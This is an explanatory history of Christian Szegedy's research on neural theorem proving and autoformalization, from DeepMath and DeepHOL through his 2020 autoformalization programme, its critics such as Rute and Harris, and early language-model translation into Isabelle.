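# Christian Szegedy's influence on autoformalization and AI-for-mathematics research

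## Neural networks meet theorem proving, 2016 to 2019

Christian Szegedy is a computer scientist who first became known at Google for work on image recognition. He contributed to the Inception networks, which classify photographs, and to batch normalization, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. He also worked on adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too slight for people to notice. In 2016 he began to publish on automated theorem proving, and his Google group, N2Formal, later worked on turning mathematics as people write it into proofs that a computer can check.

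Szegedy's motivation for the move was automated code generation, according to an interview summarized by Rute (2019) in *AI and theorem proving*, a discussion thread among users of the proof assistant Lean. A checkable proof is a kind of program, so a machine that learned to turn mathematical prose into proofs might also learn to turn the description of a task into working code.

### Proofs that a computer can check

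Mathematicians write informal mathematics, which mixes natural language with formulas and leaves many steps to the reader. Formalization means rewriting a statement or proof in a precise language that a computer can check. People do this in programs called proof assistants, such as HOL Light, Mizar, Isabelle, Coq or Lean. The work is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Autoformalization means having a machine formalize informal mathematics.

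Take the theorem that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged. A textbook would prove it by induction: the claim holds for 0, and if it holds for some number n, it also holds for the next one. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, use this theorem to show how a proof goes in HOL Light. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

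```
Goal       !x. x + 0 = x
Tactic     MATCH_MP_TAC NAT_INDUCTION
Subgoals   0 + 0 = 0
           !n. n + 0 = n ==> SUC n + 0 = SUC n
Tactic     ARITH_TAC  (on each subgoal; nothing remains)
```

The exclamation mark means "for all", the double arrow means "implies", and SUC n is the number after n. The two commands ending in TAC are tactics, which carry out one or more proof steps. The first takes a known theorem as its argument, here the principle of induction, and splits the goal into two parts. The second proves both parts using simple arithmetic.

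Tactics rely on the kernel, the small trusted part of the program that checks every inference. In HOL Light it is about 400 lines of code, and nothing counts as a theorem unless the kernel has built it from a few basic rules. This makes proof assistants attractive for machine learning, because a neural network's bad guesses can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, so it will accept a valid proof even if someone has formalized the wrong claim.

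A prover must also choose which known theorems are likely to help. This is called premise selection, and it is harder than choosing among a few dozen tactics. The example needs only one premise, which is obvious, but in the HOL Light library that Szegedy's group later used, a prover has on average about 10,000 candidates to choose from at every step.

### Before Google

In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 draft that preceded his 2020 paper, Szegedy traced the goal of autoformalization to John McCarthy, who in 1961 called the checking of mathematical proofs "one of the most interesting and useful applications" of computers. In the quoted passage, however, McCarthy discusses only checking proofs, not reading them. Donald Simon's 1990 doctoral thesis addressed the reading of number theory proofs written in natural language, and Claus Zinn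 studied the subject at length in a 2004 thesis. In Szegedy's judgment, none of this work led to even a partially useful system.

Josef Urban, of the Czech Technical University in Prague, approached the problem from formal mathematics. Mizar had one of the largest libraries of formal mathematics, and in 2003 Urban translated it into first-order logic, a simpler logic for which strong automated theorem provers already existed. An automated prover searches for a whole proof, while a proof assistant mostly checks what a person writes. The library then held about 80,000 nontrivial facts, far too many to give a prover at once. Urban (2022), in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora*, recalled that it was an open question whether a program could pick out the useful ones or whether that took some mysterious power of mathematicians.

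His answer was MaLARea, a system he began in 2006. It runs a prover over many problems, records which premises the successful proofs used, trains a learner on that record, and uses the learner to choose premises for the next round. Each new proof adds training data. Szegedy's group built a loop with the same structure thirteen years later.

With Cezary Kaliszyk, of the University of Innsbruck, Urban extended this work to other libraries, and by 2015 their combined methods proved 40% of the Mizar theorems without human help. That year, with Jiří Vyskočil, the two also published a method for learning to parse informal mathematics from texts aligned with their formal versions, and a 2017 system parsed Mizar formulas that they had first made informal. In 2018 Qingxiang Wang, working with both, trained neural translation networks on about a million generated pairs of LaTeX and Mizar sentences.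 Szegedy therefore entered a field that already had a working research programme, and in May 2019 Rute judged that Urban's and Kaliszyk's laboratories were still leading it.

By June 2016, *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) had used the word "autoformalization" for the parsing of informal mathematical texts. This may be the word's first use in print, but an earlier one could well exist. The paper's first page also contains an argument that Szegedy later made the centre of his programme: a strong prover can filter out bad translations, and good translations give the prover more to learn from. The paper does not settle who coined the term or came up with the argument, since its six authors, including Szegedy and Urban, are listed alphabetically and declare equal contributions.

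### Networks as advisers, 2016 and 2017

*DeepMath* addressed premise selection instead of translation. Given a new conjecture, the system ranked all earlier statements in the Mizar library by how likely they were to help prove it. An automated prover called E then tried to find a proof from the top 16, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024. One neural network turned the text of the conjecture into a list of numbers, a second did the same for a candidate premise, and a third used both lists to estimate the probability that the premise was useful. The best versions used convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns and are familiar from image recognition. If a symbol was defined elsewhere in the library, the system represented it by the numbers already computed for its definition.

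DeepMath used the 32,524 Mizar theorems, out of 57,917, for which an automated prover had already found a proof. On 2,742 held-out theorems, its best combination of networks led to proofs of 67.9%, compared with 65.1% for the existing method, which compares hand-designed features of formulas. The gap was wider when the prover E received only 16 premises, at 30.5% against 24.6%. These percentages are higher than they would be over the whole library, because every test theorem already had a machine-found proof. The old and new methods succeeded on different sets of theorems, and one of the networks combined with the older method covered 74.25%. The networks also led to proofs of 823 theorems that no machine had proved before.

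The next project moved to HOL Light and a more modest task. Automated steps inside a proof generate many intermediate statements, only some of which turn out to be useful. In *HolStep*, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) collected about 2.2 million such statements from some 11,400 proofs, half of them useful and half not, and trained networks to tell them apart. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A simple model that looks only at which symbols occur reached 71%, and the best convolutional network reached 83%.

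This result is weaker than it sounds. Whether a step is useful plainly depends on the theorem being proved, yet showing the network that theorem did not improve its accuracy. Kaliszyk and colleagues rightly concluded that their models were matching patterns of characters and not reasoning logically.

*Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving, Szegedy and Kaliszyk, 2017) put a neural network inside the prover E. To prove a conjecture, E adds its negation to the premises, breaks everything into short "this or that" statements called clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. At each step it must choose which clause to work on next, and a poor choice can produce millions of irrelevant clauses that keep it from finding the proof. The network scored each waiting clause against the negated conjecture. Its training data came from 91,877 machine-found proofs of Mizar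 theorems, with a tenth of the theorems held out for testing.

The network did badly on its own because it was slow. E could carry out hundreds or thousands of ordinary steps in the time the network took to score one clause. It worked better to alternate between the network and E's usual rules for 20 minutes, then use the usual rules alone for 10 minutes. Of the 25,361 theorems that earlier automated provers had failed to prove, the best network proved 1,101 this way, while E's standard strategy proved 674. (The paper's text gives the gain as 86%, but these counts make it 63%.) Together, all the methods tried proved 1,866, or 7.36% of these theorems. A larger network judged clauses more accurately but proved fewer theorems than a small, fast one because it could score fewer clauses in the time allowed.

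Others were working on the same ideas. Daniel Whalen's *Holophrasm* (2016) was an independent neural prover for another formal system, Metamath, though it fell short of the best results of the time. In Prague, Jan Jakubův, Urban and others began ENIGMA in 2017. It also guided E but used much faster learning methods. By 2019, according to Urban, it solved 70% more Mizar problems than the strategy it started from, with the same ten seconds per problem.

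### HOList and DeepHOL

In 2019 the Google group switched from guiding other people's provers to writing its own. With *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), it released a version of HOL Light that outside programs could control, a benchmark of 29,462 theorems, and a prover called DeepHOL. Kshitij Bansal is listed first, but the five names are in alphabetical order, so this paper alone does not show who led. The follow-up on learning without human proofs is better evidence that Bansal had a leading role, because he is also listed first there and the names are not in alphabetical order.

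The task was to prove each theorem using only the theorems that came before it in the library. At each step, DeepHOL chose one of 41 tactics and filled in the premises. Its neural network was a WaveNet, a convolutional design originally made for generating sound. One part of the network processed the current goal and scored the tactics, a second processed each candidate premise, and a third scored how well the premise fit the goal. A plain breadth-first search then tried the best-scoring combinations.

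DeepHOL first learned by imitation, from the steps of human proofs. It then improved in a loop:

1. The system takes the latest version of the network and draws 2,000 random theorems from the training set.
2. About 1,000 processors try to prove them, with at most 300 seconds for each theorem. The search settings vary at random, so that the proofs do not all come out alike.
3. When a proof succeeds, the system prunes it. It removes each premise in turn and reruns the step, and if the result stays the same, the premise goes.
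4. The pruned steps become new training examples. The discarded premises serve as examples of what to avoid, since the network had ranked them highly for no good reason.
5. Training continues on a fixed mixture of human proofs, older machine proofs and fresh ones, and the next round begins.

Tests used 3,225 held-out theorems from the library's section on topology, calculus and complex analysis. HOL Light's automatic tactic proved 6.1% of them when called without premises. DeepHOL proved 32.65% when trained by imitation and 38.9% with the best version of the loop.

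Other systems had learned from their own proofs before DeepHOL. MaLARea was one, and in 2018 Kaliszyk, Urban and two colleagues published a prover that used reinforcement learning and, by Urban's figures, solved 42% more test problems than the program it was built on. DeepHOL was new in doing this with deep networks, in a richer logic, while choosing premises from a large library at every step.

Much of the later gain came from a better way to represent formulas. The first DeepHOL processed a formula as a string of symbols. *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving* (Paliwal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) instead represented it as a graph, in which each part of the formula is a node linked to the parts it contains and the parts that contain it. Repeated expressions share a single node. The network passes information along the links, for twelve rounds in the best version,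 so that each node reflects its surroundings. A network trained only by imitation now proved 49.95% of the theorems.

Two side experiments by Paliwal and colleagues are as informative as their main result. A crude model that ignored the order of symbols had a success rate of 37.98%, higher than that of the original string-reading network, which suggests that the original had learned little about the structure of formulas. When they replaced every variable name with the same letter, which changes nothing mathematically, the success rate of their best network fell to 37.36%, so part of its performance had depended on the names that human authors chose.

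At first the system could not do without human proofs. It proved a few easy theorems without them, then stalled at 7.0% because it had no new proofs to learn from. Bansal and colleagues got past this by borrowing a technique from search engines. They supplemented the network's suggested premises with others that shared rare symbols with the goal, expecting that a few useless premises would do little harm and would be pruned later. When they tested this assumption beforehand, one of HOL Light's main tactics still worked 97% of the time with four random extra premises and 87% with eight, but only 6% with 32.

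With this change the loop reached 56.3%, well above imitation alone. The phrase "without human proofs" needs some qualification, because people supplied the theorems, their order and the tactics. In effect, they also supplied many of the intermediate steps, since a human-built library already breaks hard results into small lemmas. The group even used human proofs to choose its measure of similarity.

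Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, the slides of a conference talk, summed up this work in four round numbers. They hold up against the papers:

| Method | Slides | Paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with graph networks | 50% | 49.95% | Paliwal and colleagues |
| Loop without human proofs | 56% | 56.3% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Imitation plus loop | 60% | 59.9% | Bansal and colleagues |
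| Cumulative over the loop | 70% | 69.1% | Bansal and colleagues |

Unlike the others, the last figure counts every test theorem proved at some point during training, so no single version of the prover reached it. The slide's heading also mentions HOL Light's core library, whose theorems the prover could use as premises but did not have to prove.

The proofs found by the best graph network were also short, averaging 1.93 steps, although a tactic can do a lot of work in one step. Szegedy showed an example, which he labelled "cherry picked", in which DeepHOL used a single tactic and five well-chosen premises to prove a topology theorem whose human proof runs to about thirty lines.

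### Use outside Google

Other groups took up the data and practices of this early work. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) and *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* (2023) tested new networks on the *DeepMath* problems. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) calls *DeepMath* and a 2017 paper by Kaliszyk and colleagues seminal for premise selection. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, a September 2026 study of neural clause selection in the prover Vampire, still cites the 2017 work on E.

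There is less evidence of outside use for HOList. *TacticZero* (2021), a prover that also learned from scratch, cites both HOList and the paper on learning without human proofs, but the citations don't show that it used either. The best evidence of outside interest is from January 2020, when Rute (2020), in *ML for Lean*, proposed on the Lean users' forum to extend HOList to Lean. Szegedy replied that his team would be very happy to help. He had already asked Daniel Selsam, a Lean developer, about it the previous October, and Selsam had advised waiting for the next version, Lean 4.

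Rute went ahead with Lean 3 anyway. He wrote a prototype that sent Lean a goal and a tactic and got back the new goals in about a tenth of a second. Szegedy thought that was fast enough, since his own prover allowed five seconds per tactic. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI asked whether that limit was the default in the packaged version of HOList. Within hours of posting the prototype, Rute reported that he had been "too quick to claim victory" because Lean sometimes printed goals in a form it could not read back.

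## The programme of 2019 and 2020 and its first critics

DeepHOL could practise only on theorems that people had already formalized, which are a tiny part of mathematics. In the July 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy proposed to get the rest from ordinary papers and textbooks. He expected that within ten years a machine would learn to read them and so become a better mathematician than any human.

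### Why a prover should learn to read

Szegedy saw three problems with a theorem prover that works only with formal mathematics, though he admitted that he would rather do without natural language. Such a system needs a wide range of formal statements for training and testing, and few exist. It might also invent its own definitions and produce "alien mathematics" that people could not decipher. Finally, experts would have to formalize each new subject by hand before the system could work on it.

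One alternative is to let the machine explore on its own, as AlphaZero did. That program, from Google's sister company DeepMind, mastered chess, shogi and go by playing against itself. Mathematics has no opponent to supply the problems, and a machine that just derives true statements will mostly derive dull ones. Someone would have to tell it which statements are interesting, and Szegedy thought that nobody knew how. A topic that fascinated mathematicians a century ago may look trivial now, and it is hard to tell in advance which areas will prove useful. Using existing mathematics avoids this problem because people have already chosen which statements are interesting.

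Szegedy also thought it would be easier to build one system that both proves and translates than to build a system for either task alone. As he and his co-authors had already argued in *DeepMath*, each ability should help improve the other. A stronger prover, for instance, can fill larger gaps in human-written proofs. Mathematics also offers a training signal that ordinary programming lacks. A mistranslated theorem is often false and therefore has no proof, whereas a program that doesn't match its description may run without revealing the mistake.

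The signal is weak, though, because a proof search can fail when the formal statement is false or just hard to prove. Even if the search succeeds and the statement is true, it may not match the one in the source text.

The step from mathematics to general intelligence is more doubtful. Szegedy argued that mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything formal, so a machine that could learn any area of mathematics could probably cope with any science once someone had formalized it. His argument relies heavily on that condition. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* points out that formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences, where progress depends more on coding, robotics and less clearly defined tasks.

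### From a page to a formal statement

In the simplest design, a translator writes several formal versions of each sentence and a prover tries to prove or refute them. Szegedy saw four ways this could fail. The first translator may be too weak to start any improvement. If the filter on its output is too lax, the system trains on its own mistranslations and gets steadily worse. The system may produce so many unprovable statements that it stops improving. Or it may become good at one area of mathematics but never progress to another. Mathematical prose makes these failures more likely, since a paper may rely on a definition in some textbook or use one word in two slightly different senses.

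His alternative did not write out the formal statement at all. A network would predict the statement's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and a search would look for a true statement with nearly the same embedding. The loop has six steps:

1. The system receives images of pages that contain informal statements. Szegedy preferred images to text because formulas and diagrams matter in mathematics, and because people read the same pages.
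2. A vision network predicts an embedding for each statement. These embeddings are the targets.
3. A second network computes embeddings for formal statements that the system has already proved.
4. A third network guides the search. Starting from proved theorems, it chooses which rule to apply next, and to which other theorems, in order to get closer to a target.
5. When a new theorem lands near a target, a filter checks that it is a plausible translation.
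6. The theorem and the page become a training example for the vision network. The other two networks learn from the record of the search, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, let p be the page image, t(p) its correct but unknown formalization, a the vision network and e the network that embeds formal statements. Training aims at

a(p) ≈ e(t(p)).

Most statements have several correct formalizations. If e embeds statements with similar meanings close together, these formalizations all have nearly the same embedding, so it matters little which one the search finds.

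The guide in step 4 can learn from failed searches. A search that misses its target still reaches some result, and the system can train on the search as if that result had been the target. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, comes from robotics.

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The sum of two even numbers is even." The vision network turns it into a target, and the search might then go like this in HOL Light's notation, where EVEN n means that n is even and `/\` means "and":

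```
Already proved       !n. EVEN (2 * n)
Put a + b for n      !a b. EVEN (2 * (a + b))
Multiply out         !a b. EVEN (2 * a + 2 * b)
Definition of even   !m n. EVEN m /\ EVEN n ==> EVEN (m + n)
```

Every line is true, because each step applies a valid rule to proved theorems. If the networks work well, the embedding of the last line is close to the target, and the system pairs that line with the page.

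The same example shows how much depends on the filter. The search never reaches false statements, so it cannot produce the claim that a sum is even whenever one of the two numbers is even. It can still produce trivial statements, such as "if m and n are even, then m is even". Szegedy proposed to catch these by testing whether the prover can prove them without the theorems that the page relies on. He would also reject statements that are very long or repetitive. But "the product of two even numbers is even" is true, short and not much easier to prove than the original statement, from which it differs by a single symbol. Of his suggestions, only back-translation would help here. Another network turns the formal statement back into prose, and the system compares the result with the page. Szegedy called filtering one of the most critical and weakest points of the proposal, and the draft's discussion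 of it breaks off in mid-sentence.

The problem remains, although the design is no longer current. In a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2026) responded to the objection that autoformalization has no built-in check on its translations. He found Szegedy's answer, that long-term stability provides the check, "very interesting to ponder". The answer has some merit, because a wrong definition tends to cause trouble once many later theorems depend on it. But a mistranslated final result would cause no trouble, because nothing depends on it yet.

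The vision network also needs initial training data. Szegedy suggested a rough word-by-word dictionary for the first formal library, which would contain fewer than a thousand definitions, and a few hundred matched statements from the book on the Kepler conjecture. He also proposed cycle consistency, in which one network translates prose into formal language, another translates it back, and training rewards them for recovering the original. He called it "highly uncertain" how much initial data the system would need before it could improve by itself.

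A major drawback of avoiding direct translation is that the design takes only a target from the page, so the search must reach it without using the author's proof, even if a complete one is printed underneath. That might work for sums of even numbers, but a deep theorem may be thousands of steps from anything in the library. Szegedy found it hard to imagine an efficient system without backward search, which starts from the goal. He had also judged direct translation "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work", but in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues found that large language models had made it feasible.

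### HOL or Lean

Szegedy thought that the choice of proof assistant would matter little in the long run, though it needed an expressive logic, a large library and a way for users to add automation. At first he preferred the HOL family, which includes HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle. These systems had large libraries, and users could add new tactics. Their logic is higher-order, so a statement can be directly about all functions or all propositions. It is also classical, like the logic of most textbooks, so a proof can show that something exists without constructing it.

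Coq had more theorems than HOL Light, but its basic logic is constructive, which rules out some classical proofs. It also introduces the real numbers differently from most textbooks, and Szegedy feared that such mismatches would hinder a translator in its early stages. Mizar had an unclear licence and was written in Pascal, an old language that is hard to connect to modern machine learning software.

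Lean was gaining popularity, but it resembled Coq and did not yet have a significant library. The lack of a significant library was a fair but temporary objection in 2019, since the library could grow.

The preference for systems with tactics also had a drawback. In September 2020 Warrick Macmillan raised the proposal on the mailing list of Agda, a proof assistant in which people write proofs directly as programs. Macmillan, who was writing a master's thesis on translating between natural language and formal proofs, doubted in *Agda and machine learning* that the proposal was compatible with Agda, which had no tactics. He used hand-written grammar rules in his own approach and was intrigued by the contrast with Szegedy's plan to learn everything from data.

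### The published paper and the talks

The paper appeared on 17 July 2020 in the proceedings of CICM, a conference on computer mathematics. Szegedy had toned down most of the forecasts:

| | Draft, July 2019 | Published paper, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | "we will see machines to surpass humans", in the next decade | "we will see automated systems to rival humans", in the coming years |
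| A human-level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade | autoformalization "enables" it | autoformalization "could enable" it |
| Autoformalization, in the abstract | "might be still the most promising path" | "a promising path" |
| Date for matching skilled mathematicians at formalization, in the abstract | "in the not too far future" | none |

Macmillan's message, which another subscriber quotes in *Agda and machine learning* (2020), contains the published sentence on general reasoning. That sentence is not more cautious than the draft in every respect. Its "the coming years" is vaguer than the draft's "the next decade" but no later, and Szegedy called autoformalization the "fastest path" to such systems rather than the best chance. He also added to the new abstract that the system should ideally learn from unlabelled data with minimal human help.

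Twelve days later he gave the CICM talk, in which language models had a much larger place. The published paper cites several earlier language models but not GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that spring, while the slides for the talk include it. Szegedy showed how networks had grown from 60 million adjustable numbers in 2012 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and his diagram of the whole system now had a language model between the informal texts and the formal prover. His list of ideas for the future began with pretraining large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal, and still included page images, cycle consistency and hindsight replay.

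The talk also presented two newer experiments by his group. In one, a network learned to fill in missing parts of formulas, much as language models learn to predict missing words. In the other, a network used only embeddings to work out the effect of several successive rewriting steps. The second experiment was relevant to the 2019 design, which relies on embeddings keeping enough of a formula's meaning to steer a search.

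Neither experiment translated any prose. Szegedy also spoke in 2020 at AITP, a conference on AI and theorem proving, about the difficulty of matching papers on arXiv, the online archive of preprints, with the contents of theorem provers. In *Converting informal math language to Lean* (Berman and Rute, 2021), Rute recommended the recording of the talk for its account of the challenges, but the only published results he knew of were from Qingxiang Wang's work with Urban and Kaliszyk. More than two years after the draft, Szegedy's programme had attracted attention mainly for its argument.

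### From 2029 to 2026

The draft, written in July 2019, predicts a superhuman mathematician "in the next decade", which means by 2029. Szegedy based this on trends including the progress of language models, cheaper computing and, above all, AlphaZero, which had needed only days to rediscover centuries of human knowledge about its games. He acknowledged that mathematics is harder because it offers no self-play, its stock of usable theorems keeps growing, a failed proof attempt teaches little, and its many branches require different skills. He also acknowledged that most of the proofs machines had found were short. The evidence made rapid progress plausible but gave little reason to predict ten years rather than twenty.

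The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026) that he brought the date forward by three years in 2024. According to the outlet, he discussed a bet that February with François Chollet, a co-author of *DeepMath*, and others on X, and his side was that a superhuman AI mathematician would appear before June 2026. This is a second-hand account of his posts, so the evidence for the revised date is weaker than for the original.

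Urban had been far more cautious. Urban (2026) recalls in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* that in 2014 he predicted that autoformalization would take 25 years to become usable. He later expected it much sooner.

By June 2026 Szegedy could cite at least one striking result, OpenAI's refutation in May of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Other results that 新智元 lists, including the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July, came slightly too late for the bet but years before 2029. These results fit Szegedy's forecasts much better than Urban's first estimate. Whether they amount to a superhuman mathematician depends on how that term is defined, a question Szegedy's critics had raised early on.

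### Rute's doubt and Harris's questions

Jason Rute, who had tried to adapt HOList to Lean earlier that year, told other Lean users about the CICM talk on 20 July 2020. He wrote that the talk looked "quite provocative" and that he would take half a day off to attend the session (Rute, 2020, *CICM Machine Learning and Theorem Proving Session*). Szegedy answered that he was just trying to be "a conservative realist" and had only adjusted his expectations upward over the past year. The next day Rute wrote that he too had high hopes for autoformalization, but found it difficult to believe that any computer agent would "understand" and formalize his own mathematical research within ten years.

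Rute gave no reason for his doubt, and the recent advances he listed in the same message count against it. But he chose a better test than Szegedy had, because anyone can give a machine a particular paper and check whether it produces a correct formalization. The ten years run until 2030, but the doubt already looks too pessimistic. In August 2026 the AI model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days, with no unproved gaps, according to its developer, Anthropic. Mathematicians have explained that proof far more often than they have explained a typical research paper, so the two tasks are not quite alike. Still, it is hard to see why a machine could not formalize the papers Rute had in mind. A proof assistant cannot check whether the machine "understands" them, a word Rute himself put in quotation marks.

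Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected to the goal itself. On the Lean users' forum in October 2019, van Doorn, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) followed a round-table discussion with him. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted to teach computers the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He relayed Harris's suggestion that the computers might say they were not interested. Rute thought that nobody in the room knew much about AI, but he agreed that machines would need something of the human, social side of mathematics to do it well.

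Such forecasts were not new. Harris opens *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021) with Reuben Hersh's memory of how Paul Cohen had enraged him forty years earlier by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians. Unlike Cohen, Szegedy gave a date, and later that year Harris asked in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* (2021) what exactly was supposed to happen by then.

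Harris guessed that by human level Szegedy must mean the level of Fields medallists, the winners of the best-known prize in mathematics. Most mathematicians will never win one, so a machine could match nearly all of them and still fall far short of the best. The draft supports Harris's reading, since its question is whether a machine will ever reason as well as the world's best humans in most established areas of mathematics, but it gives no way to compare them with a machine. A more definite test had existed since 1983, when Edward Fredkin's foundation offered $100,000 for a theorem proved with a computer playing a major role, provided the work was good enough for a leading mathematical prize. Szegedy set no such test, so Harris's objection stands, and it explains why the 2026 forecast is so hard to score.

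Harris also asked where a machine would get its questions. He took up a challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asked whether a computer could come up with the Poincaré conjecture, even without proving it. The conjecture is, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Certain numbers that describe the holes in a surface are enough to tell one kind of surface from another. Poincaré approached the conjecture through the tempting guess that the same numbers would be enough in three dimensions, which he showed to be false in 1892. Serious mistakes in his later papers also drove his thinking forward. Harris also cited the geometer William Thurston, who thought that what matters most in mathematics exists in the conversations of a community.

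Harris and Szegedy disagreed less on this point than their statements suggest. Szegedy had also said that nobody could define what makes a statement interesting, and he expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing questions. The objection does not undermine his plan, which does not need an artificial Poincaré. But it is a reason not to call the result a human-level mathematician, because the plan leaves part of a mathematician's work to people.

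The results of 2026 do not settle whether AI can pose good mathematical questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Buzzard woke up to find the solution of the Jacobian conjecture already checked in Lean, but a person had posed that conjecture in 1939. In an essay that 新智元 summarized in October 2026, Szegedy replied that people who say AI cannot pose conjectures or build theories are describing last spring's models. He still counted choosing which areas are worth exploring among the skills that would matter more in future. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further than Harris and calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. On that view, even a machine that asked good questions would not replace mathematicians, though it might surpass them at everything Szegedy set out to automate.

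Harris suggested, half in jest, that anyone who believed mathematics was the route to general intelligence should forget about autoformalization and build a Spotify for mathematicians. It would predict what each of them would like to read next without using authors' names or keywords. To do this, it would have to learn from mathematicians' habits what they find interesting, which Szegedy had thought too hard to define.

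## Language models and the spread of the group, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, Szegedy's group published the experiment on incomplete formulas that he presented at the CICM conference a month later. The group trained a language model to guess the missing parts and tested how much mathematics the model had learned.

### Filling in formulas

In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to restore missing parts of formulas. A formula has the structure of a tree. In x = y, the equals sign joins two branches, and each could be a long expression with branches of its own. Skip-tree training removes one branch and has the model restore it. It also hides two other expressions that the model need not restore, so that the model learns to work with partial information. People don't have to label the data, because the missing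 branch is the answer. The researchers made about 26 million of these exercises from about 360,000 statements in HOList, the group's HOL Light collection.

They then tested the model on theorems it had never seen, without training it for the tests. Given "if ___, then a + x = a + y", it should fill in x = y. With eight guesses allowed, it restored the exact original for 41% of missing assumptions and 47% of missing sides of equations. Models trained on arbitrary stretches of symbols, chosen without regard to the branches, never got above 4% on either test. They tended to stop too early or too late, so they rarely produced a well-formed formula.

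When asked when xⁿ equals 1 for natural numbers, the model came closest with "x = 1 or n = 1" and "x = 0 or n = 1". The correct answer is "x = 1 or n = 0", so both attempts had the right two-case form but the wrong numbers.

A wrong guess can still be a true statement, so Rabe and colleagues passed the guesses to DeepHOL. About 26% of the completions for missing assumptions were both new and provable. Some were worthless, since anything follows from a false assumption. To weed these out, they added the provable ones to the library and found that the prover used 3,445 of the 3,857 at least once. One of the most used, at 1,728 times, was that b = a + c implies a = b − c. People had proved this for vectors many times inside longer proofs but had never added it to the library.

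This only partly answers Harris's question about where a machine would get its questions. The model could find gaps in a library, which is useful, but Rabe and colleagues acknowledged that being of some use to a prover is a low bar. When they asked one version for theorems without a prompt, 98% of the results were either proved by DeepHOL or already in the training data, and fewer than 1% were new.

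Jesse Michael Han, Jason Rute, Yuhuai Wu and others later used skip-tree data to improve another theorem prover. In 2021 Rabe and Szegedy set out the group's larger aim in *Towards the Automatic Mathematician*. They reviewed how networks had learned to predict proof steps, premises and conjectures, and discussed the main remaining obstacles.

Meanwhile, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI built GPT-f, a language model that writes proof steps for the formal system Metamath. Polu had asked about HOList on the Lean forum that January. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) reports the best result on Metamath's library up to then. It stresses the value of pre-training, in which a model first learns from other text, and of repeatedly training the model to estimate which goals in a search are promising.

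### Translation with a million matched sentences

None of these systems took prose as input. The Prague and Innsbruck researchers had already tried translating mathematical prose into formal language with the kind of neural network that translates English into German. Such a network needs a great many matched pairs of sentences, and the Kepler project offered only about 500 links between its book and its formal proof. In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) therefore used a program that turns Mizar into readable LaTeX for a journal, and trained the network to translate the LaTeX back into Mizar.

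After 11 hours of training, the best network reproduced 65.73% of 105,247 test sentences exactly. Many of the mismatches were correct translations in different words, but 54% of the test sentences also occurred in the training data. An earlier version of the network that scored 57.7% overall scored 37.6% on sentences it had not seen.

The bigger limitation was that a program had written all the "informal" text, so the experiment was weak evidence of how well a network would translate a real textbook. A follow-up by Wang, Brown and colleagues (2019), *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, also tried learning without matched pairs, which worked considerably worse. *Thinking Machines* (2025) nevertheless credits Kaliszyk, Urban and their collaborators with the first systematic attempts at neural translation into formal mathematics. The credit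 is deserved, because although they lacked data, they had the task, the method and a way to measure success four years before Szegedy's group published a translator.

### A few examples in a prompt

In May 2022, Wu and colleagues got around the shortage by using existing language models instead of training a translator. They used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, and PaLM, a general language model from Google, both of which had learned to continue almost any kind of text. They gave the model two statements with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new statement and a request to translate it, and the model continued the pattern. Wu and colleagues noted that the two examples needed little more than a change of notation. If a problem asked for a number, they added the answer so that there was something to prove.

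In one problem, girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the question is how many are left over in rows of four. Given the answer, three, PaLM produced the Isabelle on the left:

```
fixes n :: nat            n, the number of girls, is a natural number
assumes "n mod 8 = 7"     dividing n by 8 leaves 7
shows "n mod 4 = 3"       dividing n by 4 leaves 3
```

Neither example in the prompt was a word problem. Of PaLM's three versions, only the largest, with 540 billion parameters, translated this one correctly. Copying is an unlikely explanation for the correct translations, because Wu and colleagues searched the web for them and found none, and Isabelle's largest archive could have made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data.

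For the main test they used 150 random problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and longer prompts with ten examples. They checked Codex's translations by hand and judged 38 to be perfect, which is the paper's 25.3%. The rate was 17 out of 50 in number theory, 13 in algebra and 8 in intermediate algebra. With a sample of this size the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, and the people who built the system also judged its translations. Still, the result was remarkable for models that nobody had trained for the task.

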